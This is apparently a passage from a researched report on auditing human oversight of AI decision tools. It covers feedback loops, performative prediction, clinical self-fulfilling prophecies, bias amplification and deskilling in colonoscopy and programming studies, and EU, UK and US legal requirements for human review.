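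Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding some of the crimes the officer discovers, in proportion to how often the force patrols each area. If the officer goes to area A 90 percent of the time and area B 10 percent, the force ignores 90 percent of the crimes discovered in A and 10 percent of those in B. With equal crime rates, nine in ten discoveries come from A, but the force keeps equal numbers from both areas. It could instead keep every crime and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled areas.

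The researchers tested the correction in simulations based on estimated drug use in Oakland, California. In a comparison of the two areas with the most recorded incidents, the top area should have received 56.7 percent of patrols. The uncorrected urn model sent all patrols there, while the corrected model approached the right share. PredPol, a commercial crime-prediction program, gave results that varied wildly without the correction and fluctuated around the right share with it. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the distortion but did not remove it.

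These simulations assume that officers and residents record crime in proportion to its true rate, which the researchers acknowledge is doubtful. The correction also works only if every area has some chance of being visited. If commanders always send the officer to the area with the higher forecast, the other area will produce no discoveries to weight more heavily.

### Predictions that change the outcome

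A prediction can also change whether the predicted event happens. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. In their example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In a human-AI team, the effect usually depends on somebody acting on the prediction, so greater reliance strengthens the loop.

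Ordinary machine learning measures a model's average error on data that the model does not affect. Perdomo and colleagues define performative risk as its average error on the data that result from using it:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z ~ D(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's settings, Z for a case with its outcome, and D(θ) for the distribution of Z when people use that model. ℓ is the error on one case, and E means the average. Because θ appears twice, there are two ways to reduce the risk. In *Performative Prediction*, a survey of later research, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call them learning, which means predicting existing patterns better, and steering, which means pushing outcomes toward something easier to predict.

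A biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues can be adapted to loans. Suppose 70 percent of a very risky group would default if the bank predicted 50 percent, and every ten points added to the prediction raise the default rate by two points. If the bank predicts 75 percent, exactly 75 percent default. An auditor would find that the predicted and actual rates match, which makes the prediction perfectly calibrated, even though it caused some of the defaults. If the bank predicted 83 percent, about 77 percent would default. That prediction is too high, yet its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 instead of 0.188), because outcomes are easier to predict when the default rate is further from 50 percent.

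The prediction of 75 percent is performatively stable, meaning that no other prediction does better on the data this one produces, so retraining would leave it unchanged. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data never contradict them even if another model would do better once in use. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a model can be calibrated on the outcomes it causes and still have the highest possible performative risk.

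### Accurate models that harm patients

A model can harm patients and appear more accurate as a result. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that treats all its end-stage cancer patients with radiotherapy. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for people with fast-growing tumors. But those tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

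Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumors and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months. After the hospital starts using the model, 60 patients with slow-growing tumors still survive, but only 20 with fast-growing tumors do, so the policy causes 20 more deaths within six months. A common measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes now differ more.

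Conversely, if a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and doctors treat them successfully, fewer of them will have heart attacks. The model's predictions will then look worse, and an auditor could wrongly recommend withdrawing it. A change in AUC can therefore mean harm or benefit, depending on whom doctors treated before and which outcome the model predicts.

Good calibration is not reassuring either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatments, it either changed no treatments or changed them only where the change made no difference to outcomes. Their proofs cover a simple setting with two groups of patients, in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one. The paper uses simulated data, so it shows that such harm is possible under ordinary conditions but not how often it occurs.

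*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how a feedback loop could distort a hospital's data on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital might deny ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 percent, which could include people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Their survival rate may then fall because they don't receive it. If the technology improves enough to save such patients, the hospital's data will not show this, because none of them will have received it.

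### When people learn the AI's bias

Feedback loops can also change the people who use the system. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this by passing judgments from people to an AI and then to other people. They showed 50 participants sets of 12 faces, each for half a second, and asked whether each set was, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53 percent of the time.

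The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 answers. When they tested it on 300 new sets, again half of them sad, it chose "more sad" 65 percent of the time. The amplification came from inconsistency in the answers. When the researchers trained the model on correct answers with a 3-point tilt toward "more sad", its bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, it chose "more sad" every time. If a model can find no other pattern, it matches its training data best by always giving the more common answer.

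Another 50 people judged the faces before working with this biased model and chose "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time. They then completed 300 trials in which they answered, saw the model's answer and decided whether to change their own. Their initial answers gradually moved toward the model's bias, from 50.7 percent "more sad" in the first block of trials to 61.4 percent in the last.

A parallel experiment used people in place of the AI. Participants who learned from other people's answers chose "more sad" 54.8 percent of the time, not reliably more than the original group. People who then saw these participants' answers did not become reliably more biased. Both the AI's answers and the name "AI" contributed to the effect. When the researchers presented the AI's answers as a person's, the share of "more sad" answers reached 55.3 percent in the last block, and when they presented people's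 answers as an AI's, it reached 54.6 percent.

Good advice also affected people's own answers. In another task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were traveling to the right. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points while they worked with an accurate algorithm, even though they gave each estimate before seeing the algorithm's. A biased algorithm increased their bias about as much as the accurate one improved their accuracy, when both effects were measured on a common scale. However, they thought the biased algorithm had influenced them less.

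The researchers also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. Of the pictures it made of financial managers, 85 percent showed white men. After seeing such pictures, participants chose a white man as the likeliest financial manager 38 percent of the time, up from 32 percent. There was no such increase among participants who saw abstract patterns instead.

The face experiment completed only one cycle of the loop, because the researchers did not train another AI on the last group's answers. They also did not test how long the effect lasted. But the experiment raises a problem for the two-step design, which treats a person's first answer as unaided. If an officer has worked with a biased score for months, the first answer may already reflect its bias. An auditor would then not attribute an error on that claim to the AI, because the officer's answer was wrong before the advice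 appeared. The audit would therefore underestimate the AI's influence.

### Testing for a feedback loop

An auditor can start by collecting independent labels for a random sample of cases, as when checking override logs. If the model scores 90 percent against the office's reviewed labels and 80 percent against the new ones, the reviewed labels inflate its accuracy. With 400 cases, the margin of error around 80 percent is about four points, so the gap would be easy to detect. The main drawback is the time this takes from people who know the work well. If they have used the AI for years, they may repeat its mistakes even without seeing its output. Independent labels also cannot show how an untreated patient would have fared with treatment.

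A more powerful test is to keep a random share of cases away from the AI from the start. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating*, propose updating a model with data from this group, which they call a holdout set, so that the model's own predictions don't influence the update. A larger holdout set makes the updated model more reliable but denies more people any benefit of the score. The researchers developed methods for finding the best size and tried them on a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy.

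*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) points out that when going without a score would be most dangerous for patients, an inaccurate score would usually be most dangerous too, so the case for a holdout set is strongest where it is hardest to accept. Asking for volunteers avoids some of the ethical problems, but volunteers may differ from other patients and bias the updated model. Assigning whole groups, such as clinics, to the holdout set may protect patients better. Withholding scores from patients without their consent could damage trust in the health service.

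A holdout set removes the AI's influence on decisions but does not reveal every outcome. Officers who work without the fraud score still choose which claims to investigate, so the office must also investigate some claims at random. This is expensive when fraud is rare. Of the 884 claims that the model did not flag, 2 were fraudulent, so the office would find an average of one fraud per 442 investigations of such claims.

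For medical models, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly gives some clinicians access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. Such a trial would detect the harm in the radiotherapy example, which accuracy measures would miss. Comparing patients before and after the model arrives is cheaper, but other treatments may have changed in the meantime.

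If a hospital cannot leave anyone out, it could give less weight to outcomes that earlier AI predictions influenced, as *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests. This leaves less data to learn from and works only if the hospital recorded which decisions the AI influenced. The hospital could also study patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction, but there will be none if doctors always follow the prediction. If there are some, doctors may have chosen those who seemed strongest, which would make the treatment look more effective than it is.

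An organization can compare versions of its model on one set of independently labeled cases if it stores each version and adds new cases as its work changes. In the hurried office, accuracy against reviewed labels would fall only from 87 to 86 percent, while true accuracy would fall from 80 to 71 percent. The test can miss a loop that has already settled, because successive versions will then perform the same.

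Simulation is the only one of these tests an organization can run before launch. The organization can create cases with known answers, let the model's output determine which outcomes enter the next training set, and see whether the model moves away from the truth, as Ensign and colleagues did. It can also give staff models of different quality to see whether they improve on a poor one, as Sühr and colleagues did. This costs little compared with a failed launch and puts no claimant or patient at risk. But the organization has to guess how staff will behave once they are busy and used to the system. If it assumes they will fix half of the model's errors and they fix only a quarter, it may predict results like the careful office's when the real ones will be closer to the hurried office's.

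## Studies of skill and judgment over time

Staff who have used an AI for years may check it less well than they did when it arrived, because of a feedback loop that changes their skill rather than the AI's training data. An officer who relies on the fraud score studies fewer files closely, gets less practice at judging claims, and becomes worse at noticing when the score is wrong. Noticing fewer errors gives the officer less reason to doubt the score, so the officer relies on it more.

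Suppose the model is wrong on 50 of 1,000 claims. An officer who catches 40 of these errors will think the model is right 96 percent of the time. If the officer's skill fades and they catch only 20, the model will seem right 98 percent of the time, although it has not changed.

Each link in this loop needs its own evidence. Researchers could test whether reliance reduces practice by giving the score to a random half of the officers and measuring how much of each file both halves read. Testing whether lost practice weakens the ability to catch errors would require assessing the same officers before and after a long period with the score, including on claims where it is wrong, and comparing them with officers who never had it. Researchers could test whether weaker skills increase reliance by giving refresher training to a random half of the officers and seeing whether they rely on the score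 less, since they can't deliberately make officers worse at their jobs.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why such evidence is scarce. Experiments can test what people can do without AI, but only on a small scale. Usage logs cover far more people but do not show what they could do alone.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence of skill loss at work comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

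In late 2021, four Polish centers introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. This was part of a randomized trial, so the software was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with those from the three months after. The same 19 doctors, with an average of almost 28 years' experience, worked in both periods.

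| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The last row also matters for auditors, because anyone who compared only the days with AI on and off would credit the AI with a gain of 2.9 points, even though detection with AI was 3.1 points lower than before it was introduced. Chance could explain either difference. Still, Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomized trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in this way, because doctors in the trials' comparison groups had already grown used to it. Similarly, a benefits office that hides its score on a random share of claims would measure the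 effect of seeing the score on a given claim, but not the effect of having used it for years.

The study was observational and had no group of doctors who worked without AI during the same months. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. One rival explanation is that the patients changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which let the centers take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients examined without AI in the later period had a median age of 59, compared with 62 before, and adenomas are much more common in older people. The statistical adjustment only separated patients under 60 from the rest, so it may not have removed all of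 the effect of age. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, that would also explain why detection was no better with AI than it had been before.

The fall was also uneven. The rate for five female doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, which accounts for about two-thirds of the overall fall. The rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, which could be chance. Rates fell most at centers where they had started high. Groups with unusually high rates in one period tend to move back toward the average in the next, so chance may explain part of this pattern, though it is less likely to explain the overall fall.

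Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have searched less actively because they had become used to waiting for the software's marks, rather than because they had lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change for unrelated reasons within a few months. The same argument makes it doubtful that they forgot how to recognize an adenoma. The habit of waiting could disappear soon after the software is removed, whereas a lost skill would need retraining.

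### Contrary findings

The Norwegian trial *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when doctors stop using AI. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimeters. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

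| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did reliably better or worse after the AI period than before it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that during the period when researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days, so the two results are compatible if the effect of AI is temporary.

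However, the trial can't rule out a lasting loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the one in the Polish study. These doctors also found no more growths with the AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill. For the inexperienced doctors, the final phase came on average about 17 months after the first, and ordinary learning in that time could have hidden a loss. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

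Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline and doctors who started with high rates improved faster. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this "a reassuring signal", although doctors may improve over three years for many reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

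### Learning a skill with AI

Relying on AI could erode the skills of a doctor with 28 years of experience, and it might also keep a new benefits officer from acquiring skills. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied skill acquisition in 52 programmers who had to complete two tasks while learning Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant capable of writing correct code for both tasks. Everyone had up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz without AI.

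The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percent of the total (17 percent in the paper), and did not finish reliably faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing faults in code, the skill a programmer needs to catch an AI's mistakes. People without AI probably learned this skill from their own mistakes. They ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group.

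Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and found that people used the AI in six ways.

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
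| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

People who asked the AI to explain things learned more than those who only asked it to do the work. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. The table also shows a weakness of measuring reliance by how much code the AI wrote, since the people who scored 86 percent and those who scored 39 percent would look much the same.

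Participants in an unaided test may use AI anyway. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it. In the next, about 25 percent did so despite a clear warning. Shen and Tamkin then changed to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check for AI use.

AI may also affect how well people use a skill they already have. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had American adults practice fraction problems, some with GPT-5, and then removed the AI without warning for the last three problems. People who had used AI solved 57 percent of these, compared with 74 percent for people who had never had it. However, the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, and people with weak math skills could reach that minimum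 by asking the AI. When the researchers repeated the experiment with an unaided test at the start, the gap shrank to 6 percentage points (71 versus 77 percent).

In that repeat experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent. The two groups had done about equally well at the start, though they may have differed in motivation. Nobody's pay depended on correct answers, and the test came immediately after people lost access to the AI, so the experiment may have measured a brief loss of effort rather than a loss of skill.

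In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solving logic puzzles asked AI for help more often when it cost them less. Those who asked did worse once they had to work alone.

The evidence over longer periods is observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and looked in their practice records for a pattern that might indicate they were using AI in place of practice. Programmers who showed this pattern more strongly tended to improve more slowly, but the association did not appear among those linked to elite contest teams. Those contests prohibit AI, so they may select people who use it in ways that help them learn.

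### What workers say about their own thinking

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly. They described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically, for example by checking the AI's facts against another source, in 59 percent of them. Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, roughly halved the odds that a person reported critical thinking, while each extra point of confidence in their own ability raised the odds by about 30 percent.

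A survey like this is good evidence of what people believe they do and why. Forty-four participants said they lacked time to think critically, including a salesperson who could lose their job for missing a daily quota. Others doubted their own ability and accepted the AI's output by default, which is what we would expect people in the last stage of the feedback loop to report.

The survey is much weaker evidence of cause and effect. People may trust AI most on easy tasks, which need little thought anyway. The survey did not establish whether the AI's output was right, so it can't distinguish over-reliance from a sensible decision to save time, and participants couldn't report errors they hadn't noticed. In most examples, participants also said that thinking critically took less effort with AI. Lee and colleagues note that this could mean the AI supported participants' thinking, did it for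 them or led them to do less of it, or that participants were describing the work as a whole.

The survey also questioned each person only once and tested nobody's skills, so Al-Sibai's news report on it, *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills* (2025), claims a change that the researchers did not measure. Message records can confirm some self-reports. In the repeated fraction experiment, 84 percent of participants who said they had not used the AI had sent it no messages.

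### How trust changes with experience

In Lee's survey, 83 people cited trust in AI or reliance on it as a reason for not thinking critically, and some trusted it because it had worked for them before. One said that ChatGPT "usually gives good answers" to factual questions. Early impressions like this depend partly on luck. If a model is wrong on 2 percent of claims, an officer has a 36 percent chance of encountering no errors in the first 50. An officer who recognizes only half of the errors has about a 60 percent chance of noticing none.

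Experiments that follow people through a session suggest that they adjust slowly to a failing AI unless they can see its mistakes. The doctors who classified heart sounds lowered their trust only slightly, and the chess players only partly recovered after their AI got worse. Gor's trivia players, who learned the right answer almost immediately, adapted much better.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the first visible error. Anthis and colleagues compared different people who had each seen a fixed number of failures, and Dratsch's mammogram experiment gave everyone the same good start, so it had no bad start for comparison. A direct test would give two groups of officers the same recommendations, with the mistakes early for one group and late for the other, and then compare how both respond to an identical final set.

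These sessions were also far shorter than a career. An office that wants to know how trust develops has to question the same officers repeatedly and compare their answers with their decisions. Yearly averages for the whole staff can mislead, because average trust will rise if the officers who distrust the score leave, even if nobody has changed their mind.

### Whether losing a skill matters

Some doctors reply that losing a skill is acceptable if a machine does the work better. In a letter about the Polish study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), they call the change "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practice that part less and can concentrate on others, such as deciding which growths matter. The letter compares this with calculators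 and autopilot, and argues that it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing, faulty or misleading.

This reply is persuasive when outages are rare. Suppose a fraud model raises officers' accuracy from 85 to 92 percent, but their unaided accuracy later falls to 75 percent. If the system is down for 10 of every 1,000 claims, the lost skill causes one extra error, while the AI prevents about 69 in the other 990. The tradeoff would be worse if outages tended to coincide with emergencies, as they might for a pilot.

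The reply is weaker when the person's job is to catch the AI's errors, because the person uses that skill every day. If the model alone is right 90 percent of the time and the officers' checking raises that to 92 percent, losing the skill would mean 20 more wrong decisions per 1,000 claims, even if the system never went down.

The AI also has to be better on every kind of case that staff stop practicing. In another letter in the same issue, Levartovsky and Kopylov warn that software that helps doctors find adenomas may not help them find serrated polyps, another growth that can lead to cancer. A doctor who waits for the software's marks could miss these polyps.

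Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with it switched off. Separate measurements would reveal a decline, but the practice may not prevent one. The Polish doctors performed nearly half of their later colonoscopies without AI, so if AI did cause their detection rate to fall, that much unaided work was not enough to prevent it.

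## What laws require of human reviewers

The law may require a benefits office to keep an officer in the process, whether or not that officer still has the skill to catch the model's errors. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on UK public bodies, describes two legal roles for human review. The law can require it, and it can determine whether a decision counts as "solely automated", which gives the people affected separate rights. An auditor can build a test from either role, but needs to know which applies. If human review exempts a decision from the rules on solely automated decisions, the organization has a reason to exaggerate how much its reviewers do.

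### The EU's AI Act

Most of the AI Act's requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to grant or withdraw essential benefits, so the office's fraud score would probably qualify. Article 14 sets requirements for the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and Article 26 sets them for the deployer, which uses it.

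Under the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must also enable them to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay alert to the risk of automation bias, defined in the article as following the output automatically or too readily.

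Requiring awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, since students in Skitka's study who received an explanation of the bias missed as many unannounced events as those who didn't. The provider also controls only some of the causes of the bias. It designs the screen, but the office using the system decides how many files an officer must close in a day.

The deployer's duties cover part of this gap. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and tell people when a listed high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. An organization could offer two kinds of evidence for these duties:

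| Duty | Evidence on paper | Evidence from behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers understand the system's limits (Article 14) | Instructions that list known weaknesses | Reviewers can say which kinds of claim the system often gets wrong |
| Reviewers remain aware of automation bias (Article 14) | A training module | Reviewers reject wrong advice and accept correct advice on claims with known answers |
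| Reviewers can override the output (Article 14) | An override button | The log contains overrides, and most of them were right |
| Reviewers have competence, authority and support (Article 26) | Certificates and an organization chart | Reviewers have time to read each file and suffer no penalty for reasonable overrides |
| The deployer keeps logs (Article 26) | A retention policy | The office can match each recommendation to the decision that followed |

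IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that companies tend to point to an organization chart and assume that is enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that a requirement for effective oversight is hard to check with traditional compliance testing.

Article 14 does not say how much oversight must achieve to be effective. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge effectiveness by whether oversight makes harm less likely and less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and working with it to do better than either could alone. The officer who got 81 of 100 claims right, when the AI alone got 80, just meets the most demanding standard. Yet the same officer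 detected the AI's errors poorly, giving up half of their own correct answers when the AI contradicted them. An auditor therefore has to state which standard the office is supposed to meet.

Article 14 sets a more specific rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The article does not require them to use different evidence, so both could make the same mistake, as happened when a Detroit contractor confirmed the match with Robert Williams. The EU or a member state can by law exempt police, border and asylum authorities from the rule where it considers the rule disproportionate.

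### What applies in December 2026

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duty to support staff's AI literacy | February 2, 2025 (weaker wording since July 2026) |
| Articles 14 and 26, for listed uses such as hiring and public benefits | December 2, 2027 |
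| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Compliance deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

These duties do not apply to older systems outside the public sector unless their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A public benefits office that installs a fraud score in early 2027 might have until August 2030 to comply, if nobody redesigns the score before then.

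The AI literacy duty already applies, but it gives an auditor little to test. Organizations must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and under the new wording they need not guarantee any particular level of it. An organization could comply by recording who attended a course, even if nobody learned to spot a wrong score.

EU data protection law sets a stricter test. Since 2018 it has restricted decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A signature from the lender's staff does not settle whether the decision was solely automated, so an auditor would need to measure how heavily the staff rely on the score.

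The regulation gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay. These standards turn legal requirements into technical specifications that providers can use to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A standard on human oversight exists only as a draft. The German standards body DIN published it in August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* and took comments until October 7. A European standard normally still needs revision and a formal vote after the comment period.

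The draft's contents list shows a clause called "Testing for automation bias" starting on the same page as the next topic, so the clause can hardly set out a detailed test. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British listing of the same draft, describes it as intended mainly for organizations that put AI systems on the market or into service. The final standard may therefore be more useful to a vendor than to an office that wants to test its own staff.

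### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

In the UK, a person's rights over a decision can depend on what the human reviewer does. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), whose main rules on automated decisions took effect on February 5, 2026, treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement". If such a decision uses personal data and has a legal or similarly significant effect, the organization must give the person information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards do not apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement.

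In the hypothetical benefits office, one officer stopped payment on every flagged claim. If that officer simply followed the flags, the decisions were probably automated in law and the claimants were owed the safeguards. The other officer opened every flagged file and wrongly stopped payment to only eight honest people. Those eight would not be owed these particular safeguards, because a person considered their cases. The office's written procedure could be the same for both officers.

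A claimant can't see which officer handled the file. The office holds the evidence and benefits from describing its review as meaningful, so an auditor should check that description. As with override logs, it would help to have timing data and to hide the score on some claims.

The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires organizations to consider how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can specify what does or doesn't count. The test is much weaker for the intelligence services, whose decisions are exempt from the equivalent rules if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision", even if the analyst approves everything without reading it.

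In March 2026, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance titled *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, a reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organizations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

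Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on September 14, 2026, that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee argued that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission, practical power and enough time to act on that view. The committee's recommendations do not change the law.

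Independence from the output is a hard criterion to meet, because a reviewer who has absorbed an AI's bias, as Glickman and Sharot's participants did, may sincerely but wrongly report that their view is independent.

### A duty to ask about the tool

Public authorities may have duties even when their officers are meaningfully involved in a decision. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) starts from a 1976 ruling about schools in Tameside, England. A minister had ordered the council to go ahead with abolishing its grammar schools because he doubted that it could select pupils in time without the teachers' cooperation. The court found that he had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether it could. Huq argues that the same duty of inquiry should apply when AI materially influences an official's decision. The authority would have to check whether the system is suitable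 and reliable, as well as checking the facts of the case.

The benefits office's evidence of compliance might include a test of the model on the office's own claims and a record of the model's errors for groups such as self-employed people. The office could presumably do this once for all its officers. An officer who reads every file carefully but doesn't know that the model is unreliable for self-employed people may still give its score too much weight.

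The duty would be fairly easy to meet. Under later rulings, courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had, not merely because further inquiry would have been sensible. Paul Craig, a legal scholar whom Huq discusses, suggests stricter review where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq replies that the existing test can already demand more, because information about a tool becomes more important as officials rely on it more. An auditor could use Huq's questions now, but an office that failed to answer them would not necessarily have broken the law.

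### An audit of the tool alone in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools but not of the recruiters who use them. An employer that uses such a tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion must have had an independent auditor test it within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor measures how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by that of the group selected most often.

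Suppose a tool recommends 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is 45 ÷ 50 = 0.90. Recruiters then interview 40 of the recommended men and 27 of the recommended women, which lowers the ratio to 27 ÷ 40, or about 0.68. The published audit would still show 0.90. It also would not show if recruiters had corrected a biased tool.

How recruiters use a tool affects whether the law applies. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer can therefore avoid the audit by claiming to weigh the score and the interview equally. To check that claim, someone would have to study how recruiters use the score, which the law does not require.

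### Homeland Security's "not high-impact" tools

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has used human review in a similar way. A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires federal agencies to apply safeguards to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The safeguards include impact assessments, staff training and a chance to appeal, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive them.

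DHS listed several tools as not high-impact although the memorandum presumed that they were. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) reports that the department justified this by saying it does not fully rely on the tools' outputs when it makes decisions or takes action. One example is a surveillance tower that detects people near the border. DHS says the AI "merely alerts" agents when it detects something it was trained to recognize. This argument has some merit, since an agent who responds to an alert can see whether a person is there and must still decide what to do.

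Froude, an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, replies that people cannot review an output without being influenced by it. She also argues that agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go.

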